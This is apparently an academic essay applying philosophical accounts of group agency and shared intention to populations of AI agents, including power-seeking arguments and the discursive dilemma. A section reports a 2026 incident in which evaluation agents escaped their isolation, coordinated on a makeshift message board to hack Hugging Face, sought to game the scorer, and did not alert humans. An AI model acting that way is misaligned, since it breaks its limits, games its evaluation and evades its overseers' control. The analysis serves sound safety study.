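# Can an Ecosystem of AI Systems Be a Misaligned Agent? Group Agency Theory Applied to Populations of AI

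## Agents, collectives and the question about populations of AI systems

Group agency is the capacity of an organised collective to act as an agent distinct from its members. The standard examples are courts, companies, churches and states. A company can sign contracts, sue and follow a strategy that outlives everyone who adopted it, and economists predict its behaviour with the same models of rational choice that they apply to a person. The pedestrians on a street, by contrast, have no plan as a group, and "the market wants lower interest rates" is usually a loose summary of what many traders are doing. Philosophers who work on group agency try to determine which collectives are agents.

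The same distinction now matters for AI. Companies and private users run large numbers of AI systems that hand each other work, trade with one another, or act at the same time in the same world. Most safety research examines whether a single system has the goals its developers intended. But could a whole population of systems, with no unified goal, be an agent with dangerous abilities and the wrong goals? Or do abilities and goals belong only to the individual systems in it? Computer scientists have written extensively about systems of many agents. List (2021) pointed out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that they mostly study how the agents interact and less often ask whether the system as a whole is an agent.

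### AI agents and intentional agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task. Today it is usually a language model with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Definitions vary widely, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which arguably includes a thermostat. Later definitions add planning or the pursuit of goals over an extended period. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree in autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and they do not require an AI agent to have human-like mental states.

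A multi-agent system is any set of AI agents that affect one another, whether or not they share a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a cooperative example, in which a lead agent splits a literature review into parts and gives each part to a subagent, and the subagents work in parallel. A multi-agent system with assigned roles, communication and a common task, such as this one, is an AI team. An AI ecosystem is a population of AI systems with different owners and tasks that interact without a common goal or central authority.

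Even before any philosophical question about groups arises, the number of agents in an AI system depends on how "agent" is defined. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the word for a single language model given a role by a prompt, so nine prompts to one model make nine agents. But one of the definitions Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected allows an AI agent to consist of several agents working together, so the same software can count as one agent or as nine.

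List's definition of an intentional agent is useful here because it does not depend on what the agent consists of. An intentional agent is an entity, in some environment, that meets at least three conditions:

1. It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
2. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
3. It can act on its environment on the basis of these states, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

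In List's example, a woman wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there to get it. It takes both the desire and the belief to explain her trip. The conditions include nothing about neurons or consciousness, and List holds that animals, robots and organised collectives can all meet them.

A group agent is a collective that is itself an intentional agent, over and above its members. Acting together is not enough to make a collective a group agent. Striking workers may share an intention and bring about a joint effect, but on List's view the agents are still the individual workers.

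### The usual argument for catastrophe

The best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe begins with a capable agent that has the wrong goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful, agentic AI systems and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He concludes that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans and that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

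The argument depends mostly on the step from wrong goals to seeking power. This step is usually defended by appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, above all power and resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, work through the step for one system. They suppose that an AGI, which they define as an AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, has goals that its designers did not intend and could dominate humanity if it wanted to. Whatever its goals are, it can pursue them more freely once humans can no longer interfere. So it has a reason to disempower humanity, and by assumption it also has the ability.

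Thorstad thinks this argument is incomplete. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe must assume an agent that cares so little about anything else that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a related objection, that an AGI might be a bundle of competing habits with no single goal. They reply that any system that qualifies as an AGI could plan, and that a system that can plan would recognize that power is useful.

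Both sides of this dispute assume that the same AI system has a bad goal, works out that power would serve that goal, and is able to take power. Carlsmith writes of "systems" in the plural, so he allows for more than one dangerous AI, but he still assumes that each has all three properties. The inference fails if the properties are spread over different systems. If one AI has the bad goal, a second is good at planning and a third has access to the electricity grid, then none of them has both a reason to take power and the means to do so.

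Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* that most current alignment methods, from training on human feedback to monitoring a model's written reasoning, were likewise developed with a single powerful AI in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the danger more broadly. In its definition, loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the systems the opportunity. The report leaves open whether a group could jointly supply the capabilities and the propensity when no member has both.

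### Two opposed arguments

Someone who thinks that only individual systems can be dangerous agents might argue like this:

1. A capable misaligned agent must have goals of its own and abilities of its own.
2. Only individual AI systems have goals. The "goal" of a group is shorthand for the goals of its members.
3. Only individual AI systems act. The "ability" of a group is shorthand for what its members can do.
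4. An AI ecosystem is a population of individual systems, and not one more individual system.
5. Therefore an AI ecosystem cannot be a capable misaligned agent.

If this is right, developers who have aligned every system have no further agent to worry about, although the systems might still interfere with each other.

Premises 2 and 3 come from an old debate about human groups, which Fourie (2026) reviews in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Lewis held in 1948 that only individuals can act and be responsible for their actions, so a statement about what a group did is at best shorthand for the sum of its members' actions. Velasquez argued in 1983 that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He later supported this by arguing that a person literally has intentions because a person has a conscious mind to hold them, while a group has intentions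 only in an "as-if" sense, by analogy with a person or because the law treats it as having them.

That reason causes a problem when applied to AI. If only a conscious mind can have goals, a single language model may not have them either, in which case neither it nor a group could be misaligned. Anyone who wants to keep the usual catastrophe argument while rejecting group agents needs a weaker test for having a goal, one that a single AI system can pass and every population of AI systems fails.

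The opposing argument starts from List's conditions. In it, a principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system should act.

1. Anything that meets List's three conditions is an intentional agent, whatever its parts are.
2. A whole can have representational and motivational states that none of its parts has.
3. A whole can have abilities that none of its parts has.
4. If the goals of a whole differ from those its principals want it to pursue, the whole is misaligned, even if each part has exactly the goals that its own principals want.
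5. Therefore a population of AI systems can be a capable misaligned agent even when no member of it is one.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses the actor-critic algorithm as a very small example, which bears on premise 2. The algorithm is a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward an action will bring, and its objective is to keep its prediction error low. The actor chooses actions, and its objective is to get a high prediction from the critic. Neither component maximises the reward itself, but the pair behaves as if it did.

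For premise 3, Tomašev and colleagues describe a financial report that no single agent could write. One agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures from the filings, and a third runs code to analyse trends. A fourth agent delegates the work and combines the results.

In both examples, somebody arranged the parts to get that result. An ecosystem has no such designer, so the examples do not show that an ecosystem could acquire goals or abilities in the same way. Some researchers expect that it could. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that group agents such as fully automated corporations may be designed deliberately, but may also emerge from the market dynamics of AI services. Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious about markets. They suggest that a tightly organised group of AI agents may have goals distinct from its members', as a firm may. When agents merely trade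 with one another, they suggest that prices could combine many separate decisions into capacities that no participant has, but they do not suggest that the market would have goals.

The argument also has a logical gap. Premises 2 and 3 could be true of different wholes, some with goals of their own and others with abilities of their own, but the conclusion requires a single whole that has both.

### Why capability and misalignment need separate answers

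Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide emergent agency into emergent capabilities and emergent goals. A property is emergent if a whole made of many interacting parts has it but no part has it alone. In their basic example, a single termite may be unable to build a mound, but a colony builds one proficiently, so mound-building is an emergent capability. It is also an emergent goal, in the modest sense that ascribing the goal to the colony predicts its behavior very well, while it might be unreasonable to model a single termite as having that goal.

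Their AI examples are more hypothetical. Three narrow systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals, could together design dangerous compounds, a task far beyond the scope of any one of them. They illustrate emergent goals with imagined moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together they might push users' political views steadily in one direction.

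A group can gain abilities its members lack without having goals of its own, and it can have goals without gaining such abilities. The chemistry systems gain an ability by working together, but the goal may come entirely from the person who runs them. The moderation bots might behave as though they had a political aim but be quite bad at achieving it. Showing that an ecosystem can do what none of its members can therefore doesn't show that it has goals, let alone bad ones. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of simple construction robots that had built large structures without central coordination, but they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

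The word "misaligned" also has more than one sense. *Goal misalignment* means that a system pursues goals other than those its principals want it to pursue. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use this kind of definition when they describe an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. Carlsmith, as Thorstad quotes him, defines misalignment by behaviour, but he counts only unintended behaviour that arises from a problem with the system's objectives, so his definition still presupposes that the system has objectives.

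*Outcome misalignment* means that a system's regular effects conflict with human interests, whether or not the system has goals. The word "regular" excludes freak accidents. In rush-hour traffic, for example, every driver wants to get home and the road network has no goals, but the jam wastes drivers' time every evening.

Researchers who work on single AI systems often use goals and behaviour interchangeably, which is understandable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so in practice much research aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This aim works tolerably well for one system with one developer. It is harder to apply to an ecosystem, because the many owners intend different things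 and perhaps none of them intends anything for the whole. It is unclear whose wishes the ecosystem's goals, if it had any, would have to match. Outcome misalignment avoids this difficulty because it refers to people's interests rather than a principal's intentions. It also covers slow processes such as gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems gain more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence.

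We should expect the two kinds to respond differently when people intervene. A system with misaligned goals might give false information, hide its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing those goals. A traffic jam does none of these things. If a new bypass fills up until it is as slow as the old road, the drivers' separate choices fully explain the result, even though it can look like resistance.

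### Three test cases

The three cases below differ in how their members are organised, how they interact and whether they share a goal. In all three, every member runs on the same underlying model, so these differences come mainly from the members' relationships with one another and with the people they serve.

| | Software team | Trading market | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One manager, eight coders | 3,505 trading agents | One million copies of a model |
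| Who sets the task | One client | Each agent's owner | Each copy's user |
| Common goal | Yes | No | No, but similar goals |
| How members affect each other | Subtasks and shared files | Trades and prices | They do not |

The software team comes from experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). A project-manager agent reads the task, explores the existing code, divides the work into eight modules and assigns one to each coder. The coders cannot message each other, although all nine agents share a workspace. In one task, the team builds a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions require the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It cannot do both, because 28 of the 100 patients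 in the test set have sepsis and it has to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, so the average is at least $1,445. The agents share a task, but its requirements conflict, and someone, or the team as a whole, has to settle that conflict.

The trading market is a real one called DX Terminal Pro, which ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Users put their own cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, each with its own AI agent, and the agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose value depends mostly on attention. Users set five sliders, including risk and trade size, and could add a written strategy. About every five minutes, each agent could buy, sell or observe. The operator charged a fee on every trade and periodically eliminated the weakest token.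 The market was organised to some degree, but the agents had no common goal.

The agents sometimes traded together. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour, and over the whole run Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 episodes in which ten or more accounts sold within ten minutes. Holdings also became more similar, with the average overlap between two portfolios rising from 0.304 to 0.473 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). But 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows that contained both buying and selling, so the agents usually weren't all trading in the same direction. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit.

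The thought experiment of a million copies is not far-fetched, because software is easy to duplicate. Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. Suppose that each copy serves one user, and that the copies exchange no messages, share no memory and do not affect each other's work. Strictly speaking, they are then neither a multi-agent system nor an ecosystem, which makes them a useful limiting case. Their goals are similar because they were trained identically, but each copy works on its own user's task.

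Copies that never interact can still fail together. Agents built on the same base model may have correlated failures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although evidence of this from deployed systems was limited when the report appeared. If all million copies gave their users the same bad financial advice on the same morning, they could affect the market as much as a coordinated campaign, even though no copy had responded to any other.

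## Shared intention and acting together

If a million copies of a model give the same bad advice, they do the same thing without doing it together. Most philosophers explain the difference by *shared intention*, the attitudes, and the relations among them, by which several agents intend to do something together. They disagree about what these attitudes are. Part of the disagreement matters for misaligned groups, because the accounts differ on whether a group can intend something that none of its members personally intends.

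Ludwig's *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* introduces the problem with an example John Searle published in 1990. People are sitting on the grass in a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to the same shelter. In a second version, the people are dancers, and running to the shelter is part of an outdoor ballet. The movements could be identical. But in the first version each person just wants to stay dry and would run even if nobody else did, while each dancer runs as part of something the dancers are doing together.

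### Four accounts of shared intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes two claims that most people in the debate accept but are hard to reconcile. A shared intention seems to be more than a sum of individual intentions, yet every intention seems to belong to some individual's mind.

Searle keeps both claims by putting a special kind of intention, a *we-intention*, in each individual's head. A dancer's we-intention has the form "we are performing the ballet", and Searle holds that no combination of "I intend" with beliefs about other people amounts to one. He imagines business graduates who all believe that selfishness benefits humanity through the market. Each sets out to get rich for humanity's sake and knows that the others are doing the same, but they aren't cooperating. They would be cooperating if they had made a pact on graduation day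 to help humanity this way. *There Are No Primitive We-Intentions* describes a we-intention as the pursuit of a collective goal by means of one's own contribution, but disputes that this structure makes it irreducible. Searle's conditions also concern only one mind at a time, so a dancer who mistook a crowd running from the rain for the rest of the company would have a we-intention that nobody else shared.

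Michael Bratman uses ordinary individual intentions and specifies how they must be connected. In his 1993 version, you and I share an intention to do something, such as paint a house, if three conditions hold:

1. You intend that we paint it, and so do I.
2. Each of us intends that we do so because of both these intentions and in line with them, through subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between us: we both know it, we both know that we both know it, and so on.

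Subplans mesh if we can carry out all of them. If I plan to paint the whole house red and you plan to paint it blue, our subplans don't mesh. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman does not explicitly require the subplans to mesh already, so we could share the intention while still arguing about the colour. Condition 2 also rules out force. If I tie you up and drive you to New York in the boot of my car, I may intend that we go there, but your intentions play no part in it. Bratman claims only that the conditions are sufficient, which leaves room for other kinds of shared intention.

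In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Margaret Gilbert argues that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend, as a body, to do something, whatever each of them personally intends. They become jointly committed by openly expressing to one another that they are ready to commit. Suppose two people agree to hike to the top of a hill, and halfway up each privately decides to turn back soon. Gilbert would say that they still share the intention to reach the top until one of them speaks up, although neither personally intends to reach it any more. Neither can cancel the plan without the other's agreement, and each owes it to the other to keep going, so if one simply stops, the other has standing to complain. Gilbert also applies the account to large groups, including populations whose members may have little more than some feature in common.

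Raimo Tuomela distinguishes the *I-mode*, in which people act for their own reasons, from the *we-mode*, in which they act as members of a group. Shussett, in *Group Agency*, classes this as an account on which group intentions come from a change of mindset, in which a member first forms an intention as one of "us" and then bases individual intentions on it. In Tuomela's later work, the we-mode requires that members act for a reason the group gives them, that the goal is satisfied for one member only if it is satisfied for all, and that the members are collectively committed to the goal. Two neighbours who lend each other tools because each expects to borrow some are cooperating, but only in the I-mode.

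On Bratman's account, a group cannot share a harmful intention unless its members intend the harmful result. But Gilbert's example of the hikers suggests that a group of agents might stay committed to a harmful plan even after every member had privately given it up, because none had told the others.

### Acting together without a shared intention

All four accounts require quite a lot of the participants' minds. Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, argues that acting together requires no shared intention. Agents act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they jointly conform to it. Formally, a plan is a triple ⟨*A*, *G*, *h*⟩, where *A* is a set of actions, *G* is a set of purposes and *h* is a function representing how the actions depend on one another. Because the plan must help explain the conformity,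 the account excludes coincidences, such as two strangers picking up bottles on the same beach on the same day.

Salomone-Sehr's main example is a ballet company of narcissists. Each dancer would happily perform alone and intends only to follow one part, while an authoritarian choreographer has designed the whole. Only the choreographer intends to stage the ballet, and no dancer intends that they perform together, but they are clearly dancing together. Some participants may not even know they are participating. Commuters who step on footprint stickers in a subway station carry out a plan to prevent congestion, whether or not they realise it. Salomone-Sehr also argues against Gilbert, using the example of an experimental company whose dancers agree that nobody has to follow the choreography or even stay. If they all turn up and follow it anyway, they give a show together without owing each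 other anything.

This account is easy to apply to AI systems because it assumes little about their mental states. For the same reason, we cannot use it to tell whether the group has a goal. In the choreographer's company, the goal belongs to one person, and if the company were carrying out a robbery instead of a ballet, we would look to the choreographer as the misaligned agent. Salomone-Sehr also allows for common plans that nobody designed, which arise through roughly Darwinian selection among patterns of activity. An AI ecosystem would probably need something like this, since nobody plans it as a whole.

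List accepts that a group is an agent only if we need to treat it as one to explain what it does, so even a full shared intention would not make the participants a group agent. When villagers cooperate to provide a public good such as a well, their own beliefs, intentions and expected benefits explain the result, and saying that the village wants a well adds nothing. List does regard joint action as a possible ingredient of group agency, because organised groups often rely on it. But Shussett reports that List and Philip Pettit think a group agent can exist without a joint intention. They care more about how a group forms its judgements, which is difficult because majority votes on connected questions can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent.

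### Bratman's conditions for language-model agents

Bratman's account is the easiest of the four to test on software because he describes shared intention partly by its functions, which are to coordinate people's actions and plans and to give them a framework for bargaining. We can look for each of his conditions in what agents write and do.

For Bratman, an intention, unlike a wish, settles what an agent will do, so the agent looks for ways to carry it out and stops considering conflicting options. The best evidence of an intention in a language-model agent would be a plan that keeps controlling the agent's actions over many steps, including after an error or interruption. A single sentence such as "I will write the tests" is weak evidence, since a model can produce it and then do something else.

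The intention must also have the right content. Condition 1 requires a coding agent to intend that the team finish the program, but the agent might intend only to finish its own module. The difference should show when another agent's module fails, because an agent that intends only to finish its own has no reason to help.

**Interlocking intentions and meshing subplans.** An agent that silently rewrites a colleague's file because this is quicker may want the joint result, but it bypasses the colleague's intention, much as the driver bypasses that of the passenger in the boot. Meshing is easier to observe. Two coders' subplans mesh if their modules can run together, for example because both use the same data format, and the coders can check this in a shared workspace. However, the modules may fit only because a manager specified them that way. To satisfy condition 2, the coders themselves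 must intend their work to fit together, and we would expect them to adjust it when it doesn't.

**Common knowledge** is the hardest condition to meet for agents that see only messages and shared files. An agent that posts a message does not automatically know that anyone has read it, and a reader may later lose it, because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Confirmations help only partly, because an agent that confirms a message doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived. Computer scientists showed in the 1980s that no finite number of confirmations produces common knowledge when any message might get lost.

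People have the same problem with email and still plan things together, so it seems unfair to hold AI agents to the strict definition. An instruction file that every agent reads at the start, and that lists who else is reading it, would be a reasonable substitute. Copies of the same model also have an advantage over people, because each copy can expect the others to interpret a message much as it would.

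### Which of the test cases involve acting together?

| Account | Software team | Trading market | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Yes, if each coder treats its module as a contribution to a joint product | No | No |
| Bratman | Possibly, if the coders intend the joint result and know this about each other | No | No |
| Gilbert | Possibly, if the agents express a commitment to each other | No | No |
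| Tuomela | Yes, if the agents are collectively committed and act for the team's reasons | No | No |
| Common plan | Yes | No, at least over a few weeks | Only if someone plans their joint effect |

On the minimalist account, the software team acts together because the manager's division of the work explains why the modules fit. The other accounts need more evidence about the coders. The coders can't message each other, so they would have to express any commitment through the manager or in the shared files.

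Suppose that, in the sepsis task, one coder writes a rule to meet the detection target and another writes a rule to meet the cost limit. Because these requirements conflict, the two subplans cannot both succeed, but the coders might not have noticed and might sincerely intend their work to fit together. Salomone-Sehr allows for plans with unachievable purposes, as long as the participants can follow the steps, so on this account the team can act together in pursuit of a result it cannot reach.

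In the trading market, the agents that rushed to buy the same token resemble the people running from the rain. Each traded for its own user, and none bought the token as part of a common plan. A market that ran for years might be different. If owners kept copying successful strategies and dropping the rest, trading patterns that happened to support each other could survive because of that support. Calling such a pattern a plan would be a stretch, but the minimalist account doesn't rule it out.

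The separate copies normally have no common plan either, because each follows the requests of its own user. But if the developer had secretly trained them all to recommend one company's shares to raise the price, they would carry out a common plan without exchanging messages, like the commuters in the sticker example. Their behavior would be coordinated and harmful, but the goal would be the developer's.

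### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to leave messages for each other and used this improvised message board to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

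OpenAI's technical report on the incident came out on 26 August, as did an outside investigation by researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

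Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI says that the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and many started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

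The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
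| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Taken alone, these figures suggest parallel action. Nearly every agent wanted something that might help with its own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, which is also consistent with each agent acting for its own benefit.

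But unlike prospectors, who don't usually take orders from each other, the agents assigned each other work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments for earlier projects, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. During the attack itself, other coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes". The agents also developed rules for shared resources, using words such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate hesitated to break the rule that only one agent should write to the file, so it looked up what others had done before, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The first agent later returned, thanked it and held back its own changes. This is very close to what Bratman means by interlocking intentions and subplans that mesh. The rules did not always work so well.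 Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the rest. One had promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off, and another agent urged it to honour its commitment. The reluctant agent's reasoning included the line "We should obey collective", and it later cited fairness and the benefit to many others when it decided to go ahead, though the investigators did not establish whether it ran the experiment. The second agent's demand fits Gilbert's account, since it behaved as though the first owed it something. But the reluctant agent had also worked out that its own chances were already poor, and a model can learn the language of promises from human writing without being bound by any. The exchange shows that appeals to commitment can influence an agent, but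 not that the agent is bound by the commitment, as Gilbert requires.

Common knowledge was patchy. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, but the investigators found only 429 signed messages from the whole period. But agents often understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

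The incident therefore falls between parallel action and fully shared intention, with some parts closer to shared intention than others. Some small teams came close to meeting Bratman's conditions. As far as the evidence shows, the 700 attackers as a whole did not. Many joined in the vague hope of finding something useful, and it is doubtful that most intended anything for the whole group. But assignments and shared discoveries explain why much of their work fitted together, so the minimalist account applies to large parts of the attack. Even this may be somewhat generous, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

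*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studies how individually harmless messages can together support a violation, but in this case many agents on the board recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that tried. The individual agents were already willing to cheat, and on the board they found accomplices and something more ambitious to do. OpenAI still includes messages from peers among the causes of the misbehaviour, and thinks the habit of improvising channels like the board grew out of training that rewarded models for collaborating through an official tool.

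OpenAI calls the attackers an "automated agent collective", but coordination on this scale doesn't settle whether the collective was an agent in List's sense. The board had some continuity. The agent that founded it passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a larger budget, and the successor organised hundreds of others. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, including every main coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. Activity fell sharply, but nobody can say whether other agents would have taken over as coordinators, because so many possible replacements had also stopped.

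## Organised groups as agents: List and Pettit's account

The agents on the message board could have coordinated as they did without the board as a whole believing or wanting anything. Christian List and Philip Pettit give an influential account of when a group does have beliefs and goals of its own. They argue that a group gets them from its procedures for settling questions, and that these procedures can commit it to a view most of its members reject.

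### How procedures can give a group beliefs and goals

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, use the example of a promotions committee that has to judge whether a candidate has the formal qualifications, has enough experience and would work well with colleagues, and then whether to promote the candidate. We can apply the three conditions for an intentional agent to this committee. Its recorded judgments work as beliefs because its later decisions rely on them. Its brief, which might be to promote the strongest candidates, works as a goal. It acts on both when it promotes someone.

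Peter French described a similar mechanism in 1979. As Fourie summarises his view, a corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of an organisational chart and rules for making decisions. This structure combines what individuals intend and do into a decision of the corporation.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, requires an agent to pursue its goals flexibly across different situations, so one successful joint project is not enough. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but Pettit thinks it implausible to call it an agent. A robot that scans a table and sets fallen bottles upright qualifies, because it adjusts to the size, shape and position of each bottle. Pettit also imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share an intention, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if it had had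 a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has standing procedures for making new plans when its situation changes, and these survive changes of staff.

Pettit also requires human members to acquiesce, which means knowingly playing their own parts and accepting that others play theirs, even if only for the wages. Ants and bees behave more or less mechanically, so Pettit compares a colony to a body made of cells. He still treats the colony as an agent, though of a different kind from a company. AI agents that follow a team's rules without representing the team might resemble the ants, while agents that reason about what the team has decided would be closer to employees.

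Members need something to acquiesce in, and Thomas Hobbes offers the simplest option. One person speaks for the group, and the group's goals and beliefs are whatever that person declares them to be, rather than attitudes the group already had. Hobbes thought that a majority vote could also settle the group's goals and beliefs, without a dictator. Pettit thinks that majority voting fails to do this, for a reason that legal scholars discovered in the courts.

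### The discursive dilemma

Suppose that three models review a software update. Their team should release it if and only if it is secure (*p*) and meets the client's specification (*q*). The models judge as follows:

| | *p*: secure | *q*: meets the specification | *p and q*: ready for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
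| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each model's own view is consistent. The team votes two to one that the update is secure, that it meets the specification, and that it is not ready for release. This happens because each majority is made up of different models. A and B vote that the update is secure, A and C vote that it meets the specification, and only A votes for both.

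In the original legal version, three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Most think there was a valid contract, and most think the defendant did what such a contract would forbid, but most think the defendant is not liable. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on the verdict, but loses if they vote on the two legal issues and derive the verdict from the results.

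List and Pettit call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. A group wants its views to reflect those of its members on each question and also to be consistent with each other, but it can't always have both. The problem can arise even when the votes happen at different times. A political party might decide by majority in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cuts to other spending in September, its earlier decisions limit the positions it can consistently take. An AI team that works for days and keeps a log of its decisions is in the same position. Members can also vote on the group's goals, so these can conflict just as its beliefs can.

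Inconsistent majorities are sometimes harmless. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two regular programmes. Most want the diving, but most also want to keep the first programme, and most want to keep the second. Each viewer's own answers are consistent, and the three have nothing to decide together, so they just disagree. If they bought the station, they would have to choose a schedule, and the inconsistency would become a problem. The dilemma therefore matters for groups that need to act on their joint views.

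### The impossibility theorem

The obvious response is to look for a better voting rule, perhaps one with a higher threshold. List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules fails. They consider a group of at least two members who accept or reject connected propositions, including *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*". Acceptance is all or nothing, with no degrees of confidence. An aggregation procedure takes everyone's judgments and produces a set of judgments for the group. The theorem says that no procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

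1. **Universal domain.** The procedure gives a result for every combination of fully rational judgments that the members might hold.
2. **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. In other words, for each proposition and its negation the group accepts one of them, it never contradicts itself, and it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.
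3. **Anonymity.** All members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap their judgments.
4. **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The example of the three reviewers shows why. Anonymity means that the result depends only on how many models accept a proposition. Systematicity means that the same numbers lead to the same result for every proposition. Exactly two models accept each of the statements "the update is secure", "it meets the specification" and "it is not both", so the procedure has to accept all three or reject all three.

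If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it has rejected "it is not both", so by completeness it accepts that the update is both secure and up to specification. It must then accept that the update is secure, which it has rejected. Either way, the group violates collective rationality. The procedure can't avoid the problem by refusing to handle this combination of judgments, because universal domain rules that out.

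The argument doesn't depend on two votes out of three being enough, so changing the threshold doesn't help. The same problem arises for groups of every size. For a group of *n* members, choose a whole number *a* between *n*/3 and *n*/2. Let *a* members accept both *p* and *q*, *n* − 2*a* accept only *p*, another *n* − 2*a* accept only *q*, and the remaining 3*a* − *n* accept neither. Then exactly *n* − *a* members accept each of the three critical statements. In a group of five, for example, two members accept both, one accepts only *p*, one accepts only *q* and one accepts neither, so each statement has three supporters.

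### Ways out of the theorem

A group can escape by giving up any one of the four conditions, but the price varies.

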